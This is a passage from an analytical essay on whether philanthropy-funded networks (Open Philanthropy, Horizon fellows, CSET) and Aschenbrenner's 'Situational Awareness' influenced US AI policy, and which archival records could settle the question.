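Some critics think that people searching for an influential text overlook those whom wealthy donors have helped into government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Critics said the fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. They also feared that the licensing rules some people in this network favoured would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

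Horizon denied that it promoted particular policies or selected applicants for their belief in long-term risks. Its defenders add that Congress has few technical staff and cannot easily pay for more. Both sides may be partly right. Fellows can share the assumptions of the people who trained and funded them without being told what to advocate. They still have to persuade an elected member before those assumptions affect policy.

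This network does not easily explain the Manhattan Project proposal, because many of the people Open Philanthropy funded were mainly afraid of losing control of AI and would have been unlikely to propose a race to AGI with no plan for controlling it. A fellow might still have forwarded *Situational Awareness* to someone less worried, in which case the network and the essay would be parts of the same explanation.

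The network more plausibly influenced chip controls. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up CSET, the Georgetown research centre, in 2019. Its researchers studied how America and its allies could use their advantage in chips. Buchanan and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021. Defenders can answer that the government hired them for expertise it lacked, and that they had published their arguments for anyone to check. The restrictions on Huawei also show that Washington was prepared to use chips against Chinese companies before the two men arrived. CSET may therefore have had more effect on how officials designed the 2022 rule than on whether they wanted one, though only the internal drafts could confirm this.

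### Records that would settle the matter

Most of the useful records are of ordinary kinds:

- Emails could provide a smoking gun. The best would be a message from the summer of 2024 in which Kuiken or a member of the commission's staff shares the essay and says what to do with it.
- Drafts would show when the AGI recommendation first appeared. If it was in an outline from May 2024, Aschenbrenner cannot have been its source. If somebody added it days after circulating the essay, the claim would become much stronger. The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to the commission and generally opens an advisory body's drafts and working papers to the public, so these may be the easiest records to get.
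- Calendars and visitor logs could show meetings with Aschenbrenner, Schmidt or their staff, though not what anyone said there.
- Memoirs tend to flatter their authors. An admission of having borrowed an idea is more believable than a claim to have thought of it alone.
- Interviews work best if the researcher asks where an idea came from before naming any essay. It also helps to ask what the official was proposing a year earlier.

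Testing some of these claims will take a long time because the relevant records are not yet public. The CIA did not release the 1983 draft of Reagan's computer security directive until November 2007. In 2016, more than thirty years after the film WarGames, Kaplan told MIT Technology Review that people in computer security "don't know that this history exists". Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting the Biden White House's papers in January 2030, and some categories can stay closed until 2037.

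Interviews can happen sooner, while memories are fresh. Kuiken could resolve much of the first claim by saying whether he had read *Situational Awareness* before he took his idea to the other commissioners and, if so, whether he already had the idea when he read it.
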